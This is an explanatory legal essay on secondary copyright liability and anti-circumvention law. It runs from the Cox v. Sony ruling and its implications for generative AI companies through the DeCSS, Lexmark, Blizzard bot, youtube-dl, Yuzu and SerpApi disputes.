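An internet provider has an even closer relationship with its customers than a software company that sends out updates. Cox, the provider in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), served about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe. Cox responded with warnings and then suspensions, and a subscriber faced termination after thirteen notices. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified to it.

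A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeals court threw out the award so that a jury could recalculate it, but agreed that Cox was contributorily liable because it had kept serving customers it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on March 25, 2026, with six other justices joining Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion.

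Thomas wrote that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet access plainly has lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable. Very little of Posner's cost test remains after this ruling, at least for contributory liability. Thomas took his definition of a tailored service from Ginsburg's opinion in Grokster but did not settle her disagreement with Breyer, because internet access would pass under either view.

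Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to limiting liability to two routes. In Grokster, the Court had said that other fault-based rules from the common law could still apply. One is aiding and abetting, which can cover someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. Sotomayor would have applied that rule, but she thought Cox would still win because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might be anyone in a household, a dormitory or a hospital.

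She also argued that the majority had made part of the 1998 DMCA pointless. Congress had offered internet providers a safe harbor from liability if they adopted and reasonably implemented a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider has little reason to meet that condition if it faces no liability anyway. Under the new rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. Thomas answered that the safe harbor only creates a defense and does not make anyone liable. He reads the text correctly, but his answer does not explain why Congress would offer a defense that providers did not need.

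Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which Betamax buyers would infringe, while a service provider can learn that a particular customer is infringing and stop serving them. Picker makes largely the same point, and the majority rejected it as a matter of contributory liability. Thomas mentioned that internet providers cannot directly control how people use their connections, but the rule he announced has no exception for a provider that can.

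Cox is a poor test of whether Picker's idea is good policy, though. The company's main power was to disconnect customers, which would have cut off a whole household's lawful use of the internet because one member had downloaded songs. Picker's proposal makes most sense where a supplier can block the harmful use and leave everything else working, and the justices did not consider such a supplier. Thomas also reasoned that any expansion of liability for other people's infringement should come from Congress, not the courts, which is a separate question from whether a continuing duty is good policy.

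Continuing control may still matter under a separate doctrine, vicarious liability. It applies to a company that has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if the company did not intend it. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court did not review that ruling. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on the doctrine more, perhaps against services that earn money from advertising. He also thinks companies that host users' files will keep removing infringing material when notified, because they could still face vicarious or direct liability.

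### Generative AI after Cox

Lawyers quickly saw that the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* could protect generative AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for them. The Congressional Research Service expects suits to be harder to win against technology companies that do not infringe copyright themselves but supply tools that some people use to infringe.

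AI companies began citing the decision almost at once. Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability* reports that Meta raised it in one case on the day of the ruling, and that the judge in a case against the chip maker NVIDIA ordered extra briefing on it the next day. Contributory claims against AI companies have continued. Hours after the ruling, according to MLex, a federal judge in California let a group of authors add one against Meta. They allege that Meta uploaded pirated books to other people while downloading them through a file-sharing network. That claim concerns Meta's own conduct on the network, not what customers do with its models. Ochoa notes that one court has already distinguished Cox, on grounds he considers tenuous.

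Film and television companies are suing the image generator Midjourney over pictures of their characters, in a case that concerns users' misuse more directly. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports Midjourney's argument that the contributory claim must fail after Cox, because there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that Cox still permits claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Both sides therefore accept that encouragement matters. An image generator has so many lawful uses that a court is very unlikely to call it tailored to infringement, so the contributory claim probably depends on what Midjourney said and did to attract users.

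The provider of a hosted model has much finer control than Cox had, because it can refuse to draw one character while still drawing everything else. Picker's argument is therefore much stronger for a hosted model than for an internet connection. The same is not true of an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall it. On a literal reading of the Cox decision, the provider's control does not create contributory liability. But the provider may also face a claim of direct infringement, which requires no intent, because its own computers produce the picture. It could answer, as Cablevision did, that the customer made the copy. The comparison is imperfect, because Cablevision's customers chose an existing program to record, while a person who types a short request specifies little of the picture.

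## DVD decryption software

Copyright owners sued Sony, Grokster and Cox over infringement by those companies' customers. The film studios had a simpler claim against suppliers of software for copying film DVDs. Most DVDs are encrypted, so the studios could rely on section 1201's ban on circumvention tools, which did not require them to show that anyone had infringed. The studios won all three of the main cases, decided between 2000 and 2009.

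### The encryption and the license

The film studios began planning for digital discs in the early 1990s. Digital files, unlike videotapes, don't lose quality when people make copies of copies. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the studios were reluctant to release films digitally until they were sure they had adequate safeguards against piracy. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had presented to them.

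CSS scrambles a film with a mathematical procedure that depends on secret numbers called keys. Some keys are on the disc and others are in the player. A player needs the right keys to unscramble the film and show it.

The studios did not make DVD players, so they needed electronics companies to build the keys into theirs. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) came to handle the licensing. Judge Lewis Kaplan of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York described the terms in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). A manufacturer paid an administrative fee of about $9,200 for each category of membership, but no royalty. It had to keep the keys secret and could not make equipment with a digital output usable for copying. Anyone who wanted to make a DVD player therefore had to accept the license's control over what the player could do.

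CSS itself may not have prevented copying. Defense experts in the *Corley* case said that a person could copy an encrypted disc bit by bit, without decrypting it, and the copy would play normally. If so, CSS did little to stop factories from making counterfeit discs, and mainly stopped ordinary owners from getting a usable film file onto a computer. The appeals court admitted that the evidence was unclear, but thought the answer made no difference because a decrypted film was easy to copy.

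### DeCSS

In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player, working out how it functioned from the finished product. They used what they learned to write DeCSS, a free program that decrypted a DVD and saved the film as an ordinary computer file.

Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed DVD player at the time. DeCSS ran only on Windows. Johansen explained that Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs, so he had to decrypt the film on Windows first. Kaplan did not believe that playing DVDs on Linux was the program's only purpose. He thought Johansen saw cracking CSS as an end in itself and a way to show off his talent. The appeals court was more sympathetic and wrote that the record suggested Johansen was trying to develop a Linux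 player.

In November 1999 Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website. Eight studios sued him in January 2000, and Kaplan ordered him to remove the program until the trial. Corley removed it, but he urged readers to post more copies and kept a list of links to other sites that offered it. By July 2000 the list had nearly 500 links.

### Why DeCSS was illegal

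Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000, relying mainly on the design test. Johansen and Corley had admitted that DeCSS was created solely to decrypt CSS, so its makers had primarily designed it for circumvention. It also met the second ground of the tool ban because it had no other use.

The defendants argued that CSS was too weak to "effectively" control access because it used a short 40-bit key. Kaplan replied that their reading would protect only access controls that nobody could break, which don't need protection.

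The argument that DeCSS was written to play films on Linux failed because Kaplan defined the program's purpose by what the code did to the encryption. He held that the reason for writing it could matter only under one of the statute's permanent exceptions. The exception for making programs work together did not cover Corley, who had not reverse-engineered anything, and Kaplan held that it does not allow anyone to publish a circumvention tool to the whole world. The appeals court added that a Linux purpose would at most have answered the first ground for liability. Corley would still have faced the third, because his site had promoted DeCSS for copying DVDs.

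Kaplan accepted that the ban could block lawful uses, such as a film professor putting two scenes from different films on one disc for a lecture. But he held that neither fair use nor the Betamax rule protected DeCSS, because both are defenses to infringement claims and the studios had sued under section 1201. He acknowledged that this left "technologically unsophisticated persons" with no way to make some fair uses, and said this was a matter for Congress.

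Kaplan also ordered Corley to stop linking to sites that offered DeCSS. He worried that a broad rule would make people afraid to link to anything, so he required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for the link knows the program is on the other site, knows it is an illegal circumvention tool, and created or kept the link in order to spread it. This is close to an intent test, so a journalist who links to a site as part of a story about DeCSS is probably safe, but posting the program itself is illegal whatever the motive.

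### Computer code as speech

Corley appealed, arguing mainly that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001, in an opinion by Judge Jon Newman.

Newman began by accepting that computer code is speech. The First Amendment covers musical scores and mathematical formulas even though most people can't read them, so code can be speech even if most people can't read it. Programmers learn from reading each other's code, so a program can convey information to people even though a computer can also run it.

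But code also has a function. A cook has to read and understand a recipe and then do the work, whereas a person could run DeCSS with a click, without knowing how it decrypted the disc. Newman therefore treated a program as having both speech and nonspeech elements, and considered which of these section 1201 regulated.

Courts review a law more strictly if it restricts speech because of its content. Under this standard, called strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. Few laws survive it. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law needs only to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Newman compared DeCSS to a skeleton key that can open jail cells and has a slogan printed on it. A law against such keys has nothing to do with the slogan. Similarly,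 section 1201 applied to DeCSS because the program could decrypt DVDs, regardless of what a programmer might learn from reading it. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

The court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. It found that preventing unauthorized access to copyrighted films was a substantial government interest, and that Corley had not suggested a way to stop the instant worldwide distribution of DeCSS while restricting less speech. The government could have punished only the people who misused the program, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method.

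Some outside briefs proposed following a 1992 law that required digital audio recorders to allow a first copy but block copies of that copy, and charged manufacturers a royalty for copyright owners. Newman replied that Corley had no evidence that this approach was feasible for DVDs, and doubted that the First Amendment required it. He also rejected the claim that the Constitution guarantees fair use in the most convenient format, since a critic could still quote a film's dialogue or record the screen with a camcorder.

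The main criticism of this reasoning is that a program's content and function are not really separate. In a reply brief published by 2600 Magazine, Corley's lawyers argued that DeCSS was truthful information about a matter of public significance and that the ban was not content-neutral. The skeleton key is a poor comparison because it would still open the door with its slogan filed off, whereas DeCSS teaches programmers how to decrypt CSS, and that same content makes it illegal.

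At the trial, David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that source code, machine code and a plain English description can all convey the same idea, so he thought it irrational to ban only the code. Kaplan found the demonstration convincing, but noted that it might mean the order was too narrow rather than too broad. Newman noted in a footnote that some rudimentary programs could already turn English descriptions into source code. AI models now do this routinely, so publishing a program differs much less in practice from publishing a good description of it than it did in 2001.

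Another critic, Lee Tien, argued that courts were using "functionality" as a substitute for harm, although code does no harm until someone decides to run it. Kaplan agreed that it was a substitute, but thought that once a program like DeCSS was on the internet, somebody would certainly use it. He compared DeCSS to a disease that spreads from person to person, where finding the original source accomplishes little, rather than an outbreak from a poisoned well, which ends when the well is closed. Everyone who downloaded DeCSS could pass on perfect copies of the program and of the films.

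This is a good argument for stopping a dangerous program before its release, but a much weaker one for an order against a single website when hundreds of others already have the program. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but answered that a court can forbid someone to burn a pasture even if part of it is already on fire. Otherwise, defendants could escape an order by persuading other people to break the law too.

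Kaplan called his decision "a very narrow holding". It covered programs that circumvent access controls on digital copyrighted works, where there is no other practical way to prevent infringement and the law targets what the program does. The requirement that there be no other practical way would be hard to meet for many kinds of software. Newman's standard is easier for the government to meet, since the law only has to avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

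### 321 Studios and backup copies

Unlike Corley, 321 Studios was an ordinary software company. It began selling DVD Copy Plus in August 2001 and DVD-X Copy in November 2002. DVD Copy Plus was a guide bundled with two free programs and a licensed program for recording CDs. DVD-X Copy decrypted a disc, wrote the film to a blank DVD and deleted the temporary file from the computer. The company promoted both as ways to make backups. In April 2002 it sued preemptively, asking a court to declare its products lawful.

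Judge Susan Illston ruled against 321 Studios without a trial in February 2004. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) reported that she found the company's software violated the bans on tools for circumventing access controls and copy controls, and rejected the argument that the owners' right to make backups protected it. According to DWW's *US court rules 321 Studios DVD duplication software contravenes DMCA* (2004), 321 had primarily designed, produced and marketed the programs to circumvent the protection on DVDs. The programs therefore met both the design and marketing grounds for a violation. Even a customer who copied only discs they had bought would be decrypting them without the film studios' authority.

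321 also questioned whether CSS still counted as an effective lock, since all 31 keys and the decryption procedure were widely available online. In *321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2004), Illston replied that a deadbolt is still a lock even if skeleton keys are easy to find on the black market. She was right about the statute, but 321 had a reasonable policy point, because banning its products would not make the keys secret again. DWW thought the studios' victory might be "a hollow one" for this reason.

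The case for a lawful copying tool was also stronger than it had been in 2000. Kaplan had thought the ban's effect on lawful users was probably trivial, partly because nearly every film on DVD was also available on videotape, which people could copy with ordinary equipment. By the time of Illston's ruling, many films were sold only on DVD. This did not affect the outcome, because courts do not weigh lawful uses against harm under the tool ban. The court ordered 321 to stop selling both products within seven days, according to *Court Endorses Ban on DVD Copy Technology* (2004), a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

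### RealNetworks and the limits of a license

RealNetworks was more cautious. It already had a CSS license, and its RealDVD program saved a film to the user's hard drive with added protection against further sharing. Like 321, the company went to court first, on September 30, 2008, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's decision in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009). A timeline by the technology blog Manifest Technology shows that Judge Marilyn Hall Patel nevertheless issued a temporary restraining order against the product in October, only days after its launch, and a preliminary injunction in August 2009.

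RealNetworks could argue that its license gave it the copyright owners' authority, so RealDVD did not circumvent anything. Patel disagreed, concluding that the license let the company make software for playing DVDs, but not for making copies without the disc's restrictions on playback and copying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another DVD copying program bites the (courtroom) dust* (2009). Loeb & Loeb's *RealNetworks, Inc., et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc., et al* (2009) explains that the studios and the DVD CCA were therefore likely to win on both the contract and section 1201. Once the copying counted as unauthorized, RealDVD easily fit the design ground, since saving a copy was the main reason to buy it.

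The CSS license was unclear about which rules it included. Copyrights & Campaigns' *RealDVD Preliminary Injunction Order* (2009) pointed to an apparent conflict between Judge Patel's RealDVD ruling and a 2007 ruling about Kaleidescape, which made expensive home film servers. A CSS technical specification required the disc to be in the machine during playback. The California state judge in the Kaleidescape case held that the specifications were not part of the license, while Patel held that they were. A company could therefore read the license carefully, reach the same conclusion as one judge, and still lose before another.

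Patel also came closer than the earlier judges to saying that the customers were doing nothing wrong. JURIST's *Federal judge enjoins RealNetworks from selling DVD copying software* (2009) quotes her as saying that it "may well be fair use" for someone to store a backup of a DVD they own. But companies still had no right to sell that person the software to make that backup.

RealDVD's protection against sharing made no difference either. Such a safeguard would probably count in the supplier's favor under the intent test and under Posner's test of whether the supplier took affordable precautions. But the tool ban treats a program that makes one locked copy much like one that makes unlimited open copies. This is a serious weakness, because developers have no legal reason to choose the safer design.

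### CDs and DVDs compared

Unlike encrypted film DVDs, music CDs use a standard format with no encryption. A program that copies songs from an ordinary CD does not circumvent anything, so the tool ban doesn't apply to it, and the capability test protects its seller because the program has lawful uses. Some record companies later tried adding copy protection, but most CDs never had any. Apple's iTunes, released in 2001, could copy a CD into the user's music library, as could Microsoft's media player, but iTunes never copied encrypted film DVDs.

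The free code for decrypting DVDs outlasted the commercial DVD-copying products. DVD Copy Plus lasted about two and a half years, DVD-X Copy about fifteen months, and RealDVD only a few days. The decryption keys that Johansen's group exposed in 1999 were still widely available in 2004.

The law is very probably the main reason for this difference in commercial software. The encryption was no longer a serious obstacle, since 321 had built DVD-X Copy with publicly known code. RealNetworks, a well-known company, wanted to enter the market and had a product ready. Both companies stopped because of court orders rather than technical failure.

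It is much harder to tell whether the law reduced piracy. At the DeCSS trial, the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of a specific occasion when someone decrypted a film with DeCSS and sent it over the internet. Their expert had traded a copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* for one of *The Matrix* with someone he found in a chat room. An investigator had downloaded five to ten films copied from DVDs. A website listed 650 films as available, but Judge Kaplan did not accept the list as proof that they were.

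Kaplan gave more weight to the fact that advertisements for decrypted films first appeared in large numbers in late 1999, soon after the release of DeCSS. The timing suggests that DeCSS contributed, but faster internet connections were also spreading, and free compression software could make the files small enough to share. None of this evidence measures how many people used DeCSS or how many sales the studios lost. Kaplan did not think the studios needed such figures to get an order. He compared posting DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper, which forces the bank to change the lock even if nobody uses the combination.

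Even if films were pirated less than music, comparing DVDs with CDs can't show how much of the gap came from the tool ban, the encryption, the license, or ordinary differences between films and songs. Films were much harder to share. A compressed film took up about 650 megabytes, which would take about 26 hours to download at full speed over a 56-kilobit modem, common in homes at the time. A four-megabyte song would take less than ten minutes. Compressing a film was also tedious. The studios' expert spent between 10 and 20 hours matching the sound to the picture. People also had less reason to copy films, since they tend to play a favorite song many more times than a favorite film.

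The way piracy works also suggests that the ban had a limited effect on it. Once one skilled person has decrypted a film, everyone else can download the copy without needing a program like DeCSS. But a parent who wants to back up a disc needs a decryption tool. Removing easy commercial products therefore probably reduced copying by ordinary customers much more than it reduced internet piracy. Some of the customers' copying was harmful, and the studios had good reason to want to stop it, since DVD-X Copy could presumably copy a rented disc as easily as one the customer owned.

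Open Casebook lists exemptions renewed in 2024 that let users decrypt films to caption them at educational institutions or preserve them in libraries, archives and museums. But the exemptions do not lift the tool ban, so these users have to write the software themselves or rely on the free code still in circulation.

### Did legal protection make DVDs possible?

The studios' best argument for section 1201 is that it gave the public films on DVD. If the studios would not have released them without legal protection, losing the ability to make backup copies was a minor loss by comparison. By the time of Kaplan's ruling, more than 4,000 films were available on DVD in the United States and more than five million households had players. DVDs brought in about 35 percent of Warner Brothers' worldwide revenue from home video.

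The timing does not fit the simplest version of this argument. When the studios began selling DVDs in early 1997, only the encryption and the license protected the films. Congress did not pass the DMCA until October 1998. The studios may have expected a law, since they had been discussing legislation with the electronics and computer industries, and an international treaty adopted in December 1996 called for legal protection against circumvention. But they kept releasing films after DeCSS broke the encryption. In early 2004, when anyone could find the keys online, DVDs made up 39 percent of sales of video and film works, according to Illston's opinion.

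A better version of the argument is that the tool ban held the licensing system together. The license binds only the companies that sign it. Once the keys were public, a manufacturer could have ignored the license and sold a DVD player with a copy button. Licensed manufacturers would then have had a strong reason to leave and do the same. Section 1201 made such a player illegal, so a legitimate company had little choice but to keep its license. This may explain how the studios could keep selling films in a format whose encryption no longer worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Studios win injunction against controversial DVD copying software* (2009) quotes Dan Glickman, head of the studios' trade association, who called the RealDVD ruling a victory for "the rule of law in our digital economy".

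But licensing DVD decryption also gave the studios and their licensing body control over much more than piracy. They could decide whether a player was allowed to make backups and whether Linux users could watch discs they had paid for. Judge Kaplan thought the Linux problem was minor because two companies already had licenses to make Linux players. Those licenses helped Linux users who were willing to wait for a licensed product, but not programmers who wanted to write their own players.

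## Printers, emulators, downloaders and web scraping

In the DVD cases, the studios used section 1201 against software that copied films, which is close to what Congress had in mind in 1998. But the statute protects any copyrighted work behind an access control, including the software in a printer or garage door opener. It applies even when the access control is weak and there is no proof of copying. Manufacturers soon tried to use the statute to keep competitors' products off the market.

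### Printer cartridges

Lexmark sold businesses discounted toner cartridges on condition that they use each one once and return it. To enforce the deal, it put a microchip in each cartridge. Whenever someone switched on the printer, the printer and the chip each calculated a code, and the printer worked only if the codes matched. Static Control Components made a chip that passed this check and sold it to companies that refilled used cartridges. Refilled cartridges typically cost 30 to 50 percent less, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Lexmark Appeal*.

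Lexmark had a fair complaint, since some customers had accepted a lower price and then broken the agreement. But it sued the chip maker, Static Control, instead of those customers. It claimed that the check controlled access to two copyrighted programs, one that ran the printer and a tiny one on the cartridge that estimated how much toner was left. The trial judge agreed, and because Static Control had designed its chip to defeat the check, he issued a preliminary injunction against selling the chip.

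In October 2004, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction in *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* Judge Jeffrey Sutton observed that the name of the lawsuit would take up more memory than the toner program. The court thought that so small a program was probably not original enough for copyright, in which case the check protected no copyrighted work. The larger program was more likely to qualify, but Lexmark had not encrypted it, so anyone who bought a printer could read the code directly from its memory. The check stopped people from running the program but not from reading it, which Sutton compared to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.

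This reasoning saved Static Control, but a manufacturer can get around it by writing a longer program and encrypting it. Judge Gilbert Merritt agreed with the result but wanted a broader rule to prevent this. Scrivener's Error (2004), a legal blog, quotes Merritt's warning that companies like Lexmark cannot use the DMCA "to create monopolies of manufactured goods for themselves" just by changing a few of the facts.

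### Garage doors and the link to infringement

Two months earlier the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, had adopted a broader rule. Chamberlain made garage door openers with a "rolling code" that changed each time the owner pressed the remote, so a burglar could not open the door by replaying a recorded signal. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the same doors. According to Mondaq's *Circumvention Provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the rolling code was a copyrighted computer program. Chamberlain argued that Skylink's remote bypassed an access control on its software.

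The court ruled for Skylink. Its central holding, quoted by Kerr in *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*, was that section 1201 prohibits only access with "a reasonable relationship to the protections that the Copyright Act otherwise affords". A plaintiff therefore has to show that the circumvention leads to infringement or makes it easier. Chamberlain could not, because a homeowner who had bought an opener was entitled to run its software, and opening a garage door does not infringe copyright.

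The judges worried that, without this requirement, a manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence in any product, protect that sentence with trivial encryption, and use section 1201 to stop customers from buying compatible parts from anyone else.

The Federal Circuit's requirement gives more weight to lawful use, which otherwise counts for little under section 1201. A program that decrypts DVDs would probably still be illegal if most of its customers used it to keep rented films. But if only teachers bought it, to make lawful clips, its seller would have a serious defense. Congress did not write this requirement into the statute, however. The court inferred it from the balance it thought Congress intended, and conceded that the rule might create some uncertainty.

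### Game bots and the Ninth Circuit's answer

The main decision against the requirement is *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc.* (2010), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Bots can collect treasure around the clock, which is unfair to people who play by hand, and Blizzard, the game's maker, had received about 465,000 complaints about them. Its Warden software scanned players' computers and kept bot users off the servers. MDY then redesigned Glider so that Warden would not detect it.

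Using a bot broke the game's license terms but did not infringe copyright (Reed Smith, 2010). The court therefore held that MDY was not liable for helping its customers infringe, and reversed a $6.5 million judgment (Entertainment Law Matters, *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe*). But the court also held that MDY had violated the ban on tools that defeat access controls.

The judges reached that result by dividing the game into three parts: its code, its individual images and sounds, and the live experience of moving through the game world. Warden did not control access to the first two, because players already had the code on their own computers and could open the images and sounds without going online. For much the same reason, Lexmark's check did not control access to the printer program. Warden did control access to the live experience, which existed only while a player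 was connected to Blizzard's servers.

The court then rejected Chamberlain's requirement because of the statute's wording. Subsection (a) protects a copyrighted "work", while subsection (b) protects a "right" of the copyright owner. The judges inferred that subsection (a) creates a separate right to prevent access, whether or not infringement follows. They added that the acts Congress listed as circumvention, such as descrambling or decrypting a work, do not necessarily infringe copyright.

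The Ninth Circuit has the better reading of the text, though Chamberlain's rule produces more sensible results for spare parts. The Ninth Circuit left some room for those cases by saying it would consider how antitrust law affects the right to prevent access if a later defendant raised the issue. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. The Ninth Circuit's view probably matters more for software, because it binds trial courts in California, while the Federal Circuit usually hears a copyright claim only when the same lawsuit includes a patent claim.

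### youtube-dl

Most disputes over circumvention tools never reach an appeals court. On October 23, 2020, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record labels, asked Microsoft's code-sharing site GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites.

The RIAA claimed that youtube-dl violated the tool ban by getting past YouTube's "rolling cipher", a calculation that a browser must perform before YouTube will send it certain video files. It did not claim that the program's code copied anyone's music. As evidence of the program's purpose, the RIAA cited test code that used music videos by Taylor Swift, Justin Timberlake and Icona Pop. It also cited a German court that had treated the cipher as an effective protection measure. The labels had a plausible commercial grievance, because someone who has saved a song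 from YouTube has less reason to buy it and can replay it without the advertisements that help pay for it.

GitHub removed youtube-dl, along with the copies listed in the notice. When material is taken down for infringement under the DMCA, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice and usually get it restored unless the copyright owner sues. The DMCA has no similar procedure for circumvention tools, so youtube-dl's developers had no statutory way to contest the removal. GitHub also had reason to be cautious, because the ban on circumvention tools covers anyone who provides one to the public.

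The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote to GitHub on the developers' behalf in November. It explained that YouTube sends the code for the calculation to every visitor's browser, and that youtube-dl runs this code just as a browser does, without a password or secret key. It compared YouTube to a door with the instructions for opening it written on the front. The developers also replaced the tests that used the labels' songs. GitHub restored the program on November 16 and mentioned lawful uses such as preserving evidence of human rights abuses, checking facts for news stories and changing the playback speed for people with disabilities.

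No court ruled on youtube-dl, and its developers might have lost, since judges had rejected similar arguments about DVD encryption. In 2022 a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed a suit by Yout, a website that converts YouTube videos into files, because Yout had failed to plausibly allege that its service did not circumvent YouTube's protection measures.

After the dispute, GitHub changed how it handles circumvention claims. Engineers and lawyers now review each credible claim, with outside specialists if necessary. If the claim is ambiguous, GitHub leaves the code up. If the claim appears valid, GitHub normally gives the developer a chance to respond or change the code before removing it. GitHub also put $1 million into a legal defense fund for developers.

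In its transparency reports, GitHub estimates how many takedown notices allege circumvention by searching them for relevant words. The estimates are 49 notices in 2019, 63 in 2020 and 92 in 2021, the last about 5 percent of all the copyright notices GitHub processed that year. But one notice can cover thousands of copies of a program, and the count leaves out developers who withdrew a tool after a private threat or never released it.

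The new policy protects developers much better than automatic removal would, but it depends on the goodwill of a company with enough money to hire reviewers and accept some legal risk. Smaller hosts face the same potential liability and may reasonably decide that a free program isn't worth a lawsuit.

### The Yuzu emulator

An emulator is a program that lets one kind of computer run software written for another. Emulators can be lawful. In 2000, the Ninth Circuit held that it was fair use for a company to copy Sony's PlayStation software while developing a PlayStation emulator. But modern consoles use encrypted games, so writing an emulator for one also raises issues under section 1201.

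Yuzu was a free, open-source emulator for the Nintendo Switch. It did not come with Nintendo's decryption keys, so users had to supply them, for instance by extracting them from a modified console. Yuzu then used the keys to decrypt a game as it ran. On February 26, 2024, Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, in a Rhode Island federal court, claiming that it had violated the tool ban and helped users infringe copyright.

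Nintendo argued that Yuzu's primary purpose was to get around the Switch's encryption, and that leaving out the keys made no difference because the program could not run an encrypted game without them. As evidence of harm, Nintendo said that people downloaded more than a million illegal copies of *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* after it leaked and before its release in May 2023. According to the complaint, the number of people paying to support Yuzu's development doubled during that period.

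The download figure does not show how many of those people used Yuzu or would otherwise have bought the game. But an emulator that runs a new game on an ordinary computer is a closer substitute for the console than one that runs games no longer on sale, so Nintendo's concern was reasonable. Users also had lawful reasons to want Yuzu, such as playing games they owned on better hardware or keeping them playable after their consoles broke.

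Tropic Haze settled within about a week. It agreed to pay $2.4 million, stop distributing Yuzu and hand over its website. Its developers also ended work on Citra, their emulator for an older Nintendo console. The agreed judgment describes Yuzu as primarily designed to circumvent, but the judgment is not a precedent for other emulators because Tropic Haze did not contest that description. No judge considered whether the statute's exception for making programs work together might apply, or whether it mattered that users supplied the keys.

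Other programmers had already copied the code, and new versions soon appeared under names such as Suyu. GitLab, another code host, removed Suyu after a complaint. That spring Nintendo sent GitHub a notice that led to the removal of 8,535 copies of Yuzu's code. People continued to develop emulators from the code elsewhere. As with DVD decryption, the law worked against an identifiable organization that earned money from its tool, but it could not take the code out of circulation.

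### Google's suit against SerpApi

In the past year or so, the main new disputes have been about scraping, the use of software to collect information from websites. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people in Austin, Texas, sends automated searches to Google and sells the results. Its customers include marketing firms that track search rankings and AI companies that need current information from the web.

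In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small program to a visitor's browser and requires information in return. An ordinary browser returns it without the user noticing, but large automated systems usually can't. Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its automated searches as human ones and that, after getting past SearchGuard once, it passed the resulting authorization to other machines.

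Google sued SerpApi under section 1201 on December 19, 2025. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), argued that SerpApi overrides the choices of websites and rights holders about who may have their content. Google estimated that SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of automated searches a day, and complained about the cost of answering them and the damage to its relationships with companies that license content to it.

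The statute's damages provisions produce strange results at this scale. PPC Land's *SerpApi files motion to dismiss Google's DMCA scraping lawsuit* reports SerpApi's calculation that it could owe $7.06 trillion even at the minimum of $200 per violation, which corresponds to about 35 billion searches. Congress set that minimum with people who decrypt discs and sell illegal boxes in mind, not machines that send thousands of requests a second. A court is unlikely to award trillions, but a small company might still settle rather than take the risk.

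Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint on July 20, 2026, for two reasons described in PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. First, Google had not claimed copyright in its search results, which often contain nothing protected, and section 1201 does not cover a lock on uncopyrighted material. The judge dismissed that part of the case permanently. Second, although other results include licensed pictures, Google had not shown that the pictures' owners had authorized SearchGuard, as the definition of an access control requires. Google could try again on that point.

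The judge rejected several of SerpApi's other arguments, holding that a plaintiff does not have to own the copyright, that disguising automated searches can count as circumvention, and that a supplier can be liable without selling anything. These rulings would help a future plaintiff with clearer rights in the material its access controls protect.

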